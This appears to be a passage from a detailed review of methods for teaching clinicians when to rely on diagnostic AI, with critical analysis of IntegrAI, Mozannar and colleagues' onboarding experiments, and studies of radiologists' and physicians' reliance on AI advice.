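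Descriptions of medical cases have to rely on what the radiologist knows before she answers, including what the AI has reported. Radiology reports are an obvious source of captions, but they contain the diagnosis. A program that read them might produce a group such as "X-rays showing early pneumonia", and a radiologist can't apply a rule about that group while she is still deciding whether the X-ray shows pneumonia.

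### Tests on groups with a known answer

Mozannar and colleagues tested the search without human participants in two ways. They first calculated how often a person would be wrong if they obeyed every rule. For the road images, they simulated people who were right 80% of the time and whose errors were random. The AI was wrong on about 22% of images. Following the rules for ten groups brought the error rate down to 17.8% on images the search had not used, versus 18.9% or 19.0% for three other automated methods. IntegrAI tied with the best of the other methods on the exam questions, and was no better than any of them on a sentence-sentiment task.

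The other test asked whether the program could find groups that the researchers had planted. They simulated an AI and a person who were each very accurate (95%) on some types of image and poor (60%) on others, such as highways or night scenes, then compared the program's groups with the real ones. Their measure, the adjusted Rand index, looks at every possible pair of cases and checks whether both groupings put the pair together:

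(pairs together in both − number expected by chance) ÷ (highest possible number − number expected by chance)

A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0. For example, suppose six X-rays belong in two groups of three, and a program puts one X-ray in the wrong group. The correct grouping puts six pairs of X-rays together, the program's puts seven together, and four pairs are together in both. There are 15 possible pairs, so the number expected to match by chance is 6 × 7 ÷ 15, or 2.8. The measure uses the average of six and seven, 6.5, as the maximum. The score is therefore (4 − 2.8) ÷ (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32.

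IntegrAI scored 0.02 on the road images, barely better than chance, and two of the other methods scored 0.05. IntegrAI did better on the exam questions, scoring 0.17. The conference version of Mozannar and colleagues' paper gives 0.06 for the road images and 0.41 for the questions, but it limited groups to 10% of the data and required only 50% consistency. The scores evidently depend a lot on these settings, though the road-image scores were low with both.

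A search can lower the error rate without finding the real groups, because a group that only partly overlaps with the AI's weak spot still contains more of its mistakes than usual. That might be enough for software that advises the reader case by case, but for teaching, the group has to correspond to something a person can recognise. Highways look quite different by day and by night, so they may be too scattered on the map for one centre and radius to cover. Portable X-rays might be scattered too.

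### What the consistency limit does when readers are usually right

IntegrAI's consistency limit can also block useful rules, and the problem is worse with more skilled readers. To check consistency, the program labels a case "use the AI" only if the AI's answer was better than the reader's. It labels all other cases "ignore the AI", including ties, where both were right or both were wrong.

On the 200 portable X-rays, 179 cases (89.5%) get the label "ignore", so the rule to ignore the AI passes an 80% minimum. But 128 of those cases are ties, in which ignoring the AI makes no difference. On the enlarged hearts, only the 54 cases (27%) where the reader was wrong and the AI was right get the label "use", so the rule to use the AI fails, although it has the larger gain.

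A case gets the label "use" only if the reader was wrong, so a "use the AI" group that is 80% consistent must consist of cases that readers get wrong at least 80% of the time. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would be wrong only half the time, so qualified radiologists would have almost no such groups. A course built this way would warn doctors about the AI but teach them almost nothing about where it could help, even though many doctors rely on AI too little.

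The 2021 method has the opposite bias because it counts ties as "use the AI". The enlarged hearts would then pass with 186 of 200 cases. The rule to ignore the AI on portable X-rays would fail, since only 51 of those 200 cases would get the label "ignore".

If ties are left out, ignoring the AI is right in 51 of the 72 remaining portable X-rays (71%), and using it is right in 54 of the 68 X-rays showing enlarged hearts (79%). Both rules would then meet a 70% minimum but not an 80% one.

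This follows from the published definitions, which the program may not apply so strictly. The appendix to Mozannar and colleagues' paper compares the number of consistent cases with the size of the whole data set instead of the group, so no group limited to 20% of the data could meet an 80% threshold. The search also treats the limits as penalties, so a group with a high enough gain might break them. The road study produced at least one "rely on AI" rule, for highways at night, which a strict limit would probably have ruled out. Anyone adapting the program for radiologists should check how it handles ties before trusting its list.

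### Rare diseases, few readings and unequal harm

In breast screening, the most important errors are so rare that a search would need a very large archive. With a cancer rate of 0.6% and an AI that detects 85.2% of cancers, as in the earlier example of a commercial tool, collecting 50 cancers that the AI missed would take about 56,000 examinations. A case group containing a tenth of those missed cancers would include only five women whose cancer the AI missed. A hospital can add known cancers to the data, but it must then weight the cases before calculating the gain. Otherwise, a rule that finds a few more cancers but causes many false alarms will look much better than it would in practice.

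Experiments with good data on readers tend to have few patients. Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment is among the richest sources of readers' answers with and without AI, but it covers only 324 patients, so a group containing 5% of them would have 16. Many hospital archives have thousands of cases but only one reading of each, so a wrong answer may be a slip that most radiologists would not have made. Single readings can give a fair average for a large group, but they are a poor basis for labelling each case "use" or "ignore", which the consistency limit requires.

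Treating all errors as equally serious can also produce the wrong rule. On the portable X-rays, readers working alone make 30 errors and the AI makes 60. Suppose the readers miss 24 pneumonias and raise six false alarms, while the AI misses six pneumonias and raises 54 false alarms.

| Harm of a miss compared with a false alarm | Readers' errors, weighted | AI's errors, weighted | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
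| Equal | 30 | 60 | Ignore the AI |
| Twice as bad | 54 | 66 | Ignore the AI |
| Three times as bad | 78 | 72 | Use the AI |
| Ten times as bad | 246 | 114 | Use the AI |

The formula for the gain allows for this, since ℓ can weight a miss more heavily, but Mozannar and colleagues counted all errors equally in their tests. In this example, the median radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, who considered a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, should ignore the AI, while a colleague who considered it three times as bad should use it. Whoever prepares the course has to set this ratio before running the search, and clinicians should decide it rather than the programmer.

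### When the labels are in doubt

The search for cases to cover in training depends on the reference standard, which determines when the AI counts as right. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much can change with a different standard. The researchers asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI, and scored the same answers in two ways. None of the students had medical training, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how doctors would perform.

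The researchers first used labels from the public collection that had supplied both the images and the AI's training labels. A radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the images on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe). The researchers counted grade 0 as healthy and grades 2 to 4 as osteoarthritis. The main analysis excluded the 23 of 50 images that the panel put in grade 1 (doubtful).

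| | Public labels, 50 images | Panel's grades, 27 images |
|---|---|---|
| Students' accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Students' accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Final answers that agreed with wrong AI advice | 15.6% | 7.8% |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant by the public labels but not, in the main analysis, by the panel's grades. Most of it came from the 23 doubtful images. By the public labels, seeing the AI's result changed 116 answers on those images from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong. On the other 27 images, the counts were 68 and 33.

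The AI had learned from the same collection's labels, so it may have been good mainly at predicting how that collection grades borderline knees. A program searching for case groups would probably still select the doubtful knees as an excellent group for "use the AI". A course based on this group would teach doctors to copy the collection's grading patterns, and it is unclear whether that would help any patient.

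How doubtful images are handled also determines whether the course would warn the same students about osteoarthritis the AI misses or osteoarthritis it wrongly reports. When Baltay and colleagues left these images out, all the wrong advice that students accepted involved missed osteoarthritis. When they counted these grade 1 images as healthy, 247 of the 354 cases of accepted wrong advice were false alarms.

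The panel's grades weren't clearly better than the public labels. The three readers agreed only a little more often than chance (their kappa was 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and their grades were more severe overall than the public labels. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that the results depended on the standard, not that the panel was right.

A hospital could run the search with two reference standards and teach only the rules that hold under both. It could also limit the search to cases where the standards agree, but in the knee study that would leave 22 of the 50 images and remove most of the difficult ones, where doctors most need guidance. Biopsy results or later follow-up avoid the problem for some diseases. For conditions that doctors define by how an image looks, such as early osteoarthritis, there may be no firmer standard.

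### Tables and rules written by experts

A hospital may do nearly as well with a simple table that compares the AI's accuracy with readers' accuracy on each type of image. Google's team found its rule about prostate grade groups 1 and 2 this way. A table needs no map of images and no language model, and every group in it already has a name. It will miss any weakness that doesn't match a recorded category, and it may miss combinations of categories, such as portable X-rays of patients with old scars, unless someone thinks to check them.

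The table has to give figures that readers can use when deciding whether to rely on the AI. In the road study, Mozannar and colleagues showed participants the AI's accuracy on several types of image, including 86% on images with no traffic light and 62% on those with one to four. Participants were trying to work out whether there was a traffic light, so they couldn't know which figure applied. Radiologists would have the same problem if they were given a tool's sensitivity and specificity for pneumonia, because they would need to know whether the patient had pneumonia to know which figure applied. It would be more useful to tell them how often the tool is right when it reports pneumonia and how often it is right when it doesn't. The road table also left out people's own accuracy on each type of image, a comparison that Google's pathologists had lacked at first.

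Some differences in a long table will be due to chance. Mozannar and colleagues listed the types of image on which the AI's accuracy differed significantly from its average, without correcting for the number of types tested. They acknowledge that a correction might have removed many types from the list. If a hospital tests 100 types of image on which the AI is equally accurate, it should expect about five to look different at the usual significance threshold.

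Experts can suggest groups of cases that archives don't record, such as images with a particular artefact, and can describe them in words colleagues will recognise. But Mozannar and colleagues noted in 2021 that there was no standard way to write such guidelines. Experts will also tend to remember striking failures better than common ones. IntegrAI's tests compared it only with other automated methods, so nobody knows whether it would find better rules than an experienced radiologist with a good table.

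The approaches can be combined. Clinicians could list the groups they suspect, a table could cover the recorded categories, and an automated search could look for groups missing from both. A radiologist would then review the cases in each new group and try to name what they have in common. If she can't, the group is of little use for teaching.

A rule needs checking on new cases, wherever it came from, because the groups that look best in one data set have usually benefited from luck. The check also needs enough cases to distinguish a real difference from chance. If the portable X-ray rule were checked on 200 new X-rays with the same error rates, the reader would be right and the AI wrong on about 51, and the reverse would happen on about 21, a difference far too large to be chance. With 55 new X-rays, the expected split would be about 14 to 6. A split at least that uneven, in either direction,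 would occur about 12% of the time even if the reader and the AI were equally reliable.

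## Teaching the rules, and the experiments that tested the method

A rule such as "ignore the AI on portable X-rays" helps a radiologist only if she remembers it, recognises the cases it covers and acts on it. Mozannar and colleagues designed their 2023 training session with this in mind. They tested it with lay people rather than clinicians, using the road images and multiple-choice questions, so the experiments can show whether the method works at all, but not whether it would work in a hospital.

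### The steps of a session

The session starts with a few practice cases that the learner answers without the AI, so that she knows the task before she has to think about the tool. In the road study, the practice images were not blurred, and participants had to get three of them right. A radiologist already knows how to read X-rays, so she would use the practice cases mainly to get used to the software.

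Next comes the human-AI card, a one-page summary of the tool. Mozannar and colleagues call it the bare minimum that people should know before working with an AI. It has eight fields:

| Field | Card in the road study | Card for a chest X-ray tool (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI takes in | A blurry image | One frontal X-ray, without the patient's history |
| What it puts out | A prediction, a box around any traffic light and a confidence score | "Pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", a marked area and a score |
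| Source of training data | Road images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area | X-rays of adults from three hospitals |
| Source of earlier, more general training data | Left out | Everyday photographs |
| Training objective | Detect traffic lights and other objects | Miss as few pneumonias as possible |
| Average accuracy of the AI | 78% | 85% |
| Average accuracy of people | 72% | 80% |
| Accuracy on particular groups | For example, 83% for the AI on images without cars | AI and radiologists compared on portable X-rays |

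The card's figure for human accuracy can easily be wrong for the people who read it. The road card put the AI six points ahead of people, but participants who worked without the AI in the main experiment got 78.5% right, almost the same as the AI's 79%. The researchers counted some unblurred images that they had included as attention checks, which may partly explain why participants did better than the card indicated. A hospital could make the same mistake if it used radiologists' average accuracy from a published study as the figure for its own staff.

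The learner then takes one lesson for each case group. In each lesson, she answers an example with the AI's output on screen and can press a button to use the AI's answer. The software then shows her whether she was right and whether the AI was. Finally, it tells her that the example belongs to a larger group and shows the group's description, how accurate the AI and people are on that group, more examples, and the rule.

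The learner answers first so that she commits to a decision about the AI, and the feedback corrects it while she still remembers her reasons. She can't learn from one example which other cases the lesson applies to, so she also needs the description and the other examples. After the last lesson, she repeats the ones she got wrong, much as language-learning apps repeat missed words.

Teaching examples need more careful selection than in the published method. The program picks a random case from those labelled with the group's rule, and the label "ignore the AI" includes ties, where the AI did as well as the reader. Of the 179 portable X-rays with that label in the earlier example, the AI was right on 119. In about two-thirds of lessons, a radiologist would therefore be told to ignore the AI just after it had given her a correct answer. Course designers should instead pick one of the 51 X-rays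 where the reader was right and the AI was wrong.

### An invented lesson for a chest X-ray tool

Every detail of this lesson is made up, including the figures.

| Step | What the radiologist sees or does |
|---|---|
| Example | A portable X-ray of a patient lying flat in intensive care. The AI marks the base of the right lung and reports pneumonia with a score of 88%. |
| Answer | She presses "Use AI answer". |
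| Feedback | "You and the AI both answered pneumonia. A CT scan on the same day showed no pneumonia." |
| Case group | "This is one of a group: portable X-rays of patients lying flat on which the AI reports pneumonia at the base of a lung. A shallow breath crowds the blood vessels there, and the AI often mistakes them for pneumonia." |
| Accuracy | "In 200 past cases of this kind, the AI was right in 84 (42%). Radiologists working alone were right in 166 (83%). They found 72 of the 84 pneumonias and raised 22 false alarms." |
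| More examples | Twelve X-rays from the group, five with pneumonia and seven without, and two similar X-rays of patients standing up, on which the AI is usually right. |
| Rule | "On these X-rays, ignore the AI's report and decide from your own reading." |
| Repeat | She accepted a wrong answer, so the lesson comes back at the end of the session. |

The radiologist can recognise this group before she knows the diagnosis, because it depends only on how the X-ray was taken and what the AI reported. The twelve further examples have roughly the same share of pneumonias as the whole group. If they were all false alarms, she might conclude that the AI is always wrong about such X-rays. The two X-rays from outside the group show her where the rule stops applying. This idea comes from the 2021 version of the method, which paired similar cases that called for opposite decisions.

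The accuracy figures also show that radiologists who follow the rule and ignore the AI miss 12 pneumonias but avoid 94 false alarms (116 from the AI, minus their own 22). The rule is a good one as long as a missed pneumonia is less than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. A different X-ray from the group would be better for the repeat than the same one, since the radiologist may remember the answer.

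### The 2021 experiment

In the first version, Mozannar and colleagues asked learners to work out the rules for themselves. They recruited 150 online workers in the United States, 50 for each of three groups, to read passages from Wikipedia and answer questions about them. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, so the researchers knew the correct lessons, such as "the AI is bad at questions about films".

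One group had nine lessons. After each example, the learners saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and a list of typical words from similar questions, and then wrote down a rule. They then took a 15-question test with their rules on the screen. They could let the AI answer a question for them, but had to decide without seeing its answer. A second group had no lessons but had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

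Half of the learners (25 of 50) wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their words matched the correct answer:

| Participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 50 with lessons | 58.2 |
| The 25 who wrote accurate rules | 62.8 |
| The 25 who did not | 53.5 |
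| All 50 without lessons | 57.6 |

The nine-point difference between the two halves is statistically significant, but it doesn't prove that learning the rules improved anyone's answers. People who read carefully are likely to write better rules and also to answer more questions correctly. If the lessons had no effect and the rules people wrote only reflected how carefully they read, the results could look the same, with one half above the untaught group, the other below it, and the average almost equal to it. The untaught group's advantage makes the comparison harder to interpret, because it may have cancelled out some benefit from the lessons.

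The taught group as a whole scored only 0.6 points higher than the untaught group, although Mozannar and colleagues say in their 2023 paper that the earlier training improved performance by 5%. A difference of about five points appears only if we compare the successful half of the taught group with the untaught group, or the whole taught group with the third group. The third group's lessons were built with LIME, a method that highlights the words that most influenced an AI's answer. That group scored 52.9, and only 14 of its 50 members wrote accurate rules.

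Knowing the rules also didn't guarantee that people used them. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so someone who handed it questions at random would score about 47 out of 100 on them. Someone who followed accurate rules perfectly would score close to 100 on the questions they handed over, at least on the nine topics in the lessons. The learners with accurate rules scored only 53 on the questions they handed over, even though they had the rules in front of them. They scored 74 on the questions they answered themselves.

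### The 2023 experiment

The 2023 session added ready-made rules, the human-AI card, and the repeat of failed lessons. Mozannar and colleagues tested the session with 50 new participants in each group, using four groups for the road images and three for the questions. Each person judged 20 images or answered 15 questions under each assigned condition. Some groups covered two conditions, working both with and without live recommendations after their lessons.

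A live recommendation is a message beside the AI's answer that gives the rule for that case and describes the group the case belongs to. "Rival lessons" in the table used groups from DOMINO, a program that looks for an AI's errors without considering people's errors. "Button" is the share of answers for which participants pressed "Use AI Answer".

| Condition | Road images: correct | Button | Questions: correct | Button |
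|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 78.5% | | 52.8% | |
| AI without people | 79.0% | | 72.9% | |
| With AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| With AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% | 40.6% |
| With AI, after rival lessons | 80.4% | 24.4% | Not tested | |
| With AI, after lessons, plus live recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 34.5% |
| With AI and live recommendations only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 34.2% |

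On the road images, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without them. The p-value is 0.042 after a correction for six comparisons, which is reasonable but not strong evidence of a benefit. The data are consistent with a benefit of anywhere from about 1.5 to 9 points. Participants who took the lessons also answered faster, in 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8.

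The evidence that the rules caused the improvement is weaker. Mozannar and colleagues argue that practice alone can't explain it, because the rival lessons did not significantly improve accuracy. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so they may have worked equally well. The rival lessons also stopped after the feedback, without a description, figures or a rule. Even if they were worse, the experiment couldn't show whether the choice of groups or the missing steps was responsible.

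The descriptions of the road groups were so vague that few participants could have used them to tell the groups apart. Learners may have benefited mainly from judging ten blurred images and seeing the correct answers, which would have made them better at spotting traffic lights. The researchers could have settled this by testing learners without the AI after the lessons, but they didn't.

The button is also a poor measure of reliance. Participants were told not to press it if they had reached the same answer on their own, and the published rates combine correct and wrong advice. So the rise from 16.5% to 25.5% doesn't show whether people accepted more good advice, more bad advice or both. With live recommendations, the same people pressed the button for two-thirds of the images, a jump the paper doesn't explain, and their accuracy fell back to almost exactly the AI's.

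### Why the lessons made no difference on the questions

The questions came from 14 school and university subjects, and the AI was GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Participants scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. The margin of error is nearly five points either way, so the lessons could have raised or lowered scores by a few points.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people, so following it was usually the right choice anyway. Each answer also came with a one-sentence explanation, and some explanations made it explicit that the AI couldn't answer the question, which warned participants when they needed it.

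The card may be a better explanation. All participants saw it, including those who had no lessons, and for this task it listed the AI's accuracy by subject, such as 85% for management and marketing and 42% for global facts. One lesson taught participants to rely on the AI for marketing, where it was right 92% of the time and people were right 40% of the time. Participants could tell that a question was about marketing before answering it, so they could already learn much of this lesson from the card. The road card was harder to use because some of its figures depended on the answer.

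This suggests that a hospital should try the card before it pays for lessons. If clinicians can easily recognise the groups on the card, lessons may add little. Every group that used the AI in either task had already seen the card, so the experiment can't show how much the card helped.

### Recommendations without training

People in the experiment who got recommendations about when to trust the AI, but no training, performed worse, according to MIT News. Mozannar told the outlet that recommendations alone seem to confuse people, and that "people also don't like being told what to do".

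The results support this for one task at most. On the questions, people who had only the recommendations scored 69.8%, compared with 75.0% for those who had neither recommendations nor lessons. The p-value is about 0.04 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.101 after it, so the drop may well be due to chance. These participants also took about six seconds longer per question.

On the road images, people with only the recommendations were 81.4% accurate, compared with 77.2% for people without them. This difference may be chance too (corrected p = 0.206), but it isn't evidence of harm. People with only the recommendations were just 1.2 points less accurate than people who had taken the lessons, which is too small a gap to show that lessons work better. The clearest advantage of the lessons was speed, since people with only the recommendations took longer, at 8.7 seconds per image.

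So the experiment gives a hospital no good reason to reject on-screen recommendations or to prefer them to training. Wrong recommendations can do harm, as Mozannar also pointed out, and an untrained clinician would find the errors harder to notice.

### Which stage fails

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out why the lessons had failed on the questions. At the time, they knew of no other study that had carried out the whole method, from finding the groups to testing the learners. They divided the method into four stages: collecting the AI's right and wrong answers, finding and describing patterns in the errors, teaching the patterns, and measuring the result.

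They first checked whether there were any patterns worth teaching, using two measures:

- *Coverage* = the AI's errors in the group ÷ all its errors.
- *Error ratio* = the AI's wrong answers in the group ÷ its right answers in the group.

High coverage means one lesson addresses many errors, and a high error ratio means the warning is usually worth following. On the 200 portable X-rays in the earlier example, the AI is wrong 60 times and right 140 times, so the error ratio is 0.43. If the tool made 400 errors in the whole archive, coverage would be 15%.

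Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the AI is wrong at least one time in three. Five types of school mathematics problem met this threshold for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors on that test. For the more capable GPT-4o, only one type did, and it accounted for 11.2% of errors. Better tools may therefore have fewer error patterns to teach.

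These measures leave out the reader's own accuracy, so they are risky for choosing medical lessons. The portable X-rays would narrowly miss the cut-off, although readers do better there without the AI. A group in which the AI is wrong 40% of the time would meet it, even if radiologists were wrong half the time on their own and needed the AI's help. Stringham and colleagues say that medicine may call for a lower cut-off, but no cut-off based only on the AI's errors can solve this problem.

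The second stage was the weak one. The researchers already knew which subjects and types of problem the AI was bad at, so they could test whether four automated methods would find them. A language model scored how well each description matched the known weakness, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its scores agreed closely with a person's. IntegrAI, the program behind the 2023 lessons, averaged between 2.4 and 3.25 across the tests. Descriptions that score 3 often leave out something essential. For abstract algebra, IntegrAI's description mentioned complex problem-solving and logical reasoning, which a learner could apply to almost any mathematics question.

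A much simpler method is to give GPT-4o all of the AI's wrong answers and ask what they have in common. It did better on five of the seven tests when neither method had the AI's written reasoning. This is a reason to try the simple method first, although the comparison covers only text questions, and its scoring gives credit for finding known weaknesses without deducting anything for reporting ones that don't exist.

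Poor descriptions probably don't explain the failure on the questions in 2023, however, because most of IntegrAI's descriptions for that task clearly named a subject. Stringham and colleagues reused those descriptions in their own experiment and reported that the teaching worked.

### Predicting the AI's mistakes

In that experiment, Stringham and colleagues measured whether people could predict when the AI would fail, rather than whether they answered the questions correctly. They argue that accuracy may not reflect what a person has learned, since she may rightly decide not to use the AI and still not know the answer. The distinction matters in medicine too, because a radiologist who knows that both she and the AI are unreliable on a case can ask a colleague or order another scan, options the participants in 2023 didn't have.

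The researchers tried to recruit people online, but many gave nonsensical reasons for their choices or misunderstood the task. They turned instead to 20 people they knew, doctoral students in language technology and their friends. For each of 20 questions, participants said that they would use the AI, that they would not, or that they were uncertain. They then studied the AI's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same 20 questions again.

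Eighteen of the 20 participants improved (p = 0.0009). The average gain was 11 percentage points for people with a graduate-level background in computer science and 20 points for the others. The experiment had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the questions twice.

A larger problem is that five of the questions matched none of the patterns in the lessons, and the expected answer was apparently "uncertain". Participants got none of these right beforehand, when they had no patterns to compare them with, and 63% right afterwards. If these questions counted towards the total, they alone would have raised the average by about 16 points (63% of a quarter of the questions), which is roughly the whole improvement. Participants may have learned when to choose "uncertain" without getting better overall at predicting the AI's mistakes.

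Correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, which the lessons had named as a weakness of the AI, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, which the lessons didn't mention. Stringham and colleagues suspect that participants had learned to trust the AI on sociology and also trusted it on moral questions because the two seemed similar. In the same way, a radiologist who has learned to trust a tool on enlarged hearts might also trust it when fluid around the heart only makes the heart look enlarged.

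People can also apply lessons about an AI's weaknesses too broadly. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which tested a related exercise in debugging an AI, warns that emphasising an AI's weaknesses may lead people to underestimate it and rely on it too little. A course could guard against both problems by adding practice cases that seem to belong to a group but don't, so that clinicians learn where each rule stops applying before they use it with patients.

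## What training has changed in clinicians' use of AI

Several research teams have trained clinicians to use a diagnostic AI, but none of the studies in this section compared trained clinicians with untrained ones using the same tool. The clearest result so far is that a short tutorial can teach radiologists what a tool does well and badly. It is still unclear whether they then make better use of its advice.

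A convincing study would compare trained and untrained clinicians using the same tool on the same cases, and count how often each group accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Mozannar and colleagues' experiments included untrained groups, but the participants were lay people.

### Two tutorials for a lung nodule tool

The most direct test of onboarding compared two versions of a tutorial. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) recruited 20 doctors from seven Dutch hospitals, nearly all of them radiologists or radiology residents. The doctors assessed lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers, on CT scans. The AI marked nodules, classified each one as benign or malignant, and showed its confidence level.

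All the doctors first had a tutorial built around three scans, which included obvious cancers, harmless spots that the AI had marked and nodules it had missed. Half the doctors only read the explanations (the "informative" version). The other half also answered four questions about what they expected from the tool and got feedback on their answers (the "reflective" version). In each version, half the doctors saw AI output that listed each nodule's characteristics, such as its size and solidity, which made four groups of five.

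The doctors correctly answered an average of 5.7 out of 11 questions about the tool before the tutorial and 8.6 after it. Scores rose significantly with both versions of the tutorial, with no significant difference between the two. Some of the gain may have come from doctors being more willing to guess, because the scoring counted "I do not know" as wrong. Scores did not rise further after the doctors had used the tool on seven more scans. Ewals and colleagues take this as a sign that onboarding matters, though seven scans is very little practice.

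The tutorials did not significantly change the doctors' stated trust in the tool. Trust fell during the seven scans among doctors who saw the nodules' characteristics (p = 0.02), but not among the others. Some doctors noticed that the AI gave different predictions for nodules with similar characteristics. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the loss of trust may have been appropriate, since the AI could be inconsistent. But the participants did not know that two radiologists had written the characteristics by hand. The characteristics weren't the AI's reasoning, so a mismatch between them and the predictions is weak evidence that the AI was unreliable.

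The doctors assessed each of the seven scans alone and then again with the AI's results, which gave 140 pairs of assessments. They changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 pairs, their estimate of the chance of cancer in 32 and their follow-up advice in 12. None of these figures differed significantly between the tutorials or between the two kinds of AI output.

The sample was too small to rule out a useful difference. Ewals and colleagues chose its size to detect a difference as large as 30% versus 10% in how often doctors used the AI's recommendations. Their results imply a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way for changes in reported nodules and about 21 points for changes in the estimated chance of cancer, after allowing for the similarity among each doctor's answers. If doctors had changed their answers in 25% of cases after one tutorial and 15% after the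 other, the study would probably not have detected the difference.

Counting changed answers also doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. The researchers checked this only for follow-up advice, where correct recommendations rose from 94 to 100 out of 140. Seven wrong recommendations became right and one right recommendation became wrong. All seven scans in the study came from patients with lung cancer, so it can't show whether the doctors would have ordered unnecessary scans for healthy patients. The AI wrongly marked at least one spot on four scans, but the researchers did not analyse what the doctors did with those marks.

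### Feedback on one's own record

Another way to train radiologists is to show them how well they have done with the tool so far. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this with eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy, who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans. Biopsy results served as the reference standard.

In the first round, each radiologist judged 75 cases alone, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final answer. At least 30 days later, they looked at a page of feedback and had to answer a question about it. They then judged 100 cases, 50 of them repeated from the first round, with the AI's answer on screen from the start.

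The appendix gives enough detail to calculate both measures of reliance for the first round. The radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings:

| | Readings | Radiologist switched | Radiologist held firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 109 | 29 (27%) | 80 (73%) |
| AI wrong | 72 | 8 (11%) | 64 (89%) |

So relative AI reliance was 27% and relative self-reliance was 89%. Like the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, these radiologists resisted most wrong advice but also rejected most of the right advice they needed. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before they saw the AI's answer to 66.2% afterward, while the AI alone was 69.3% correct. Individuals seem to have varied widely. One radiologist accepted right advice in four of the five cases where it was needed, while two others accepted it in one of 12 such cases and one of 13.

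The feedback page showed each radiologist's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity with and without the AI, and the same measures for the AI alone. It also showed how often the radiologist had disagreed with the AI and how often she had changed her answer for better or worse. The average participant would have seen that she disagreed about 23 times and changed about five answers, three or four from wrong to right and one or two from right to wrong.

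These counts look reassuring because they cover only the answers the average participant changed. She also kept her own answer 18 times when the AI disagreed, and the AI was right ten of those times. She could have guessed this from the AI's higher overall accuracy, but a direct count would have made it much easier to see that she relied on the AI too little.

The feedback did not measurably improve the radiologists' performance. On the 50 cases that appeared in both rounds, they were 65.7% accurate with the AI before the feedback and 64.7% afterwards. The AI alone scored 70.0%. Each of the radiologists' figures has a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so the feedback may have had a small effect that the study could not detect.

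The design also can't isolate the feedback, because the researchers changed the order of reading at the same time. In the second round, the radiologists saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Without a first answer, there is no way to calculate the two reliance measures again. The older approach, which looks only at final answers, gives these figures:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
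| Final answers that followed wrong advice | 65% | 68% |
| Final answers that rejected right advice | 20% | 18% |

Both changes are small shifts toward following the AI more. Half of the cases in the second round were new, which could explain the changes without any effect of feedback or reading order.

The radiologists also did not seem to think better of the AI after seeing the figures. Their average rating of its accuracy fell from 2.4 to 2.1 out of 5, and their trust from 3 to 2.5. With only eight participants, these shifts may mean little.

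Overall accuracy figures may also be the wrong kind of feedback. In the surveys, participants said that the AI made them more confident about lesions in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate, but also that it performed poorly there. Comparing their accuracy with the AI's by zone could have helped settle whether to rely on it there. Chen and colleagues told the radiologists how accurate the AI was on average, which could encourage them to follow it more or less often but could not help them decide on which scans to follow it.

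### General training in AI

Physicians with general AI training can still follow a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions.

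The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive ChatGPT's original suggestions. The others received suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group a physician belonged to graded the answers, including the evidence for each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases with the original suggestions and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

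The average probably understates the effect of a wrong suggestion. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with correct suggestions, the difference on the three with wrong ones would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong suggestion was presumably even larger.

The trial shows that physicians who have taken this course can still be misled. Because both groups took it, the trial can't show whether the course made them harder to mislead. Testing that would require a comparison with untrained physicians. If wrong suggestions lowered untrained physicians' scores by 25 points (an invented figure) rather than the 14 points seen in trained physicians, the course would have prevented an 11-point loss, but if both dropped by 14 points, it would have prevented none.

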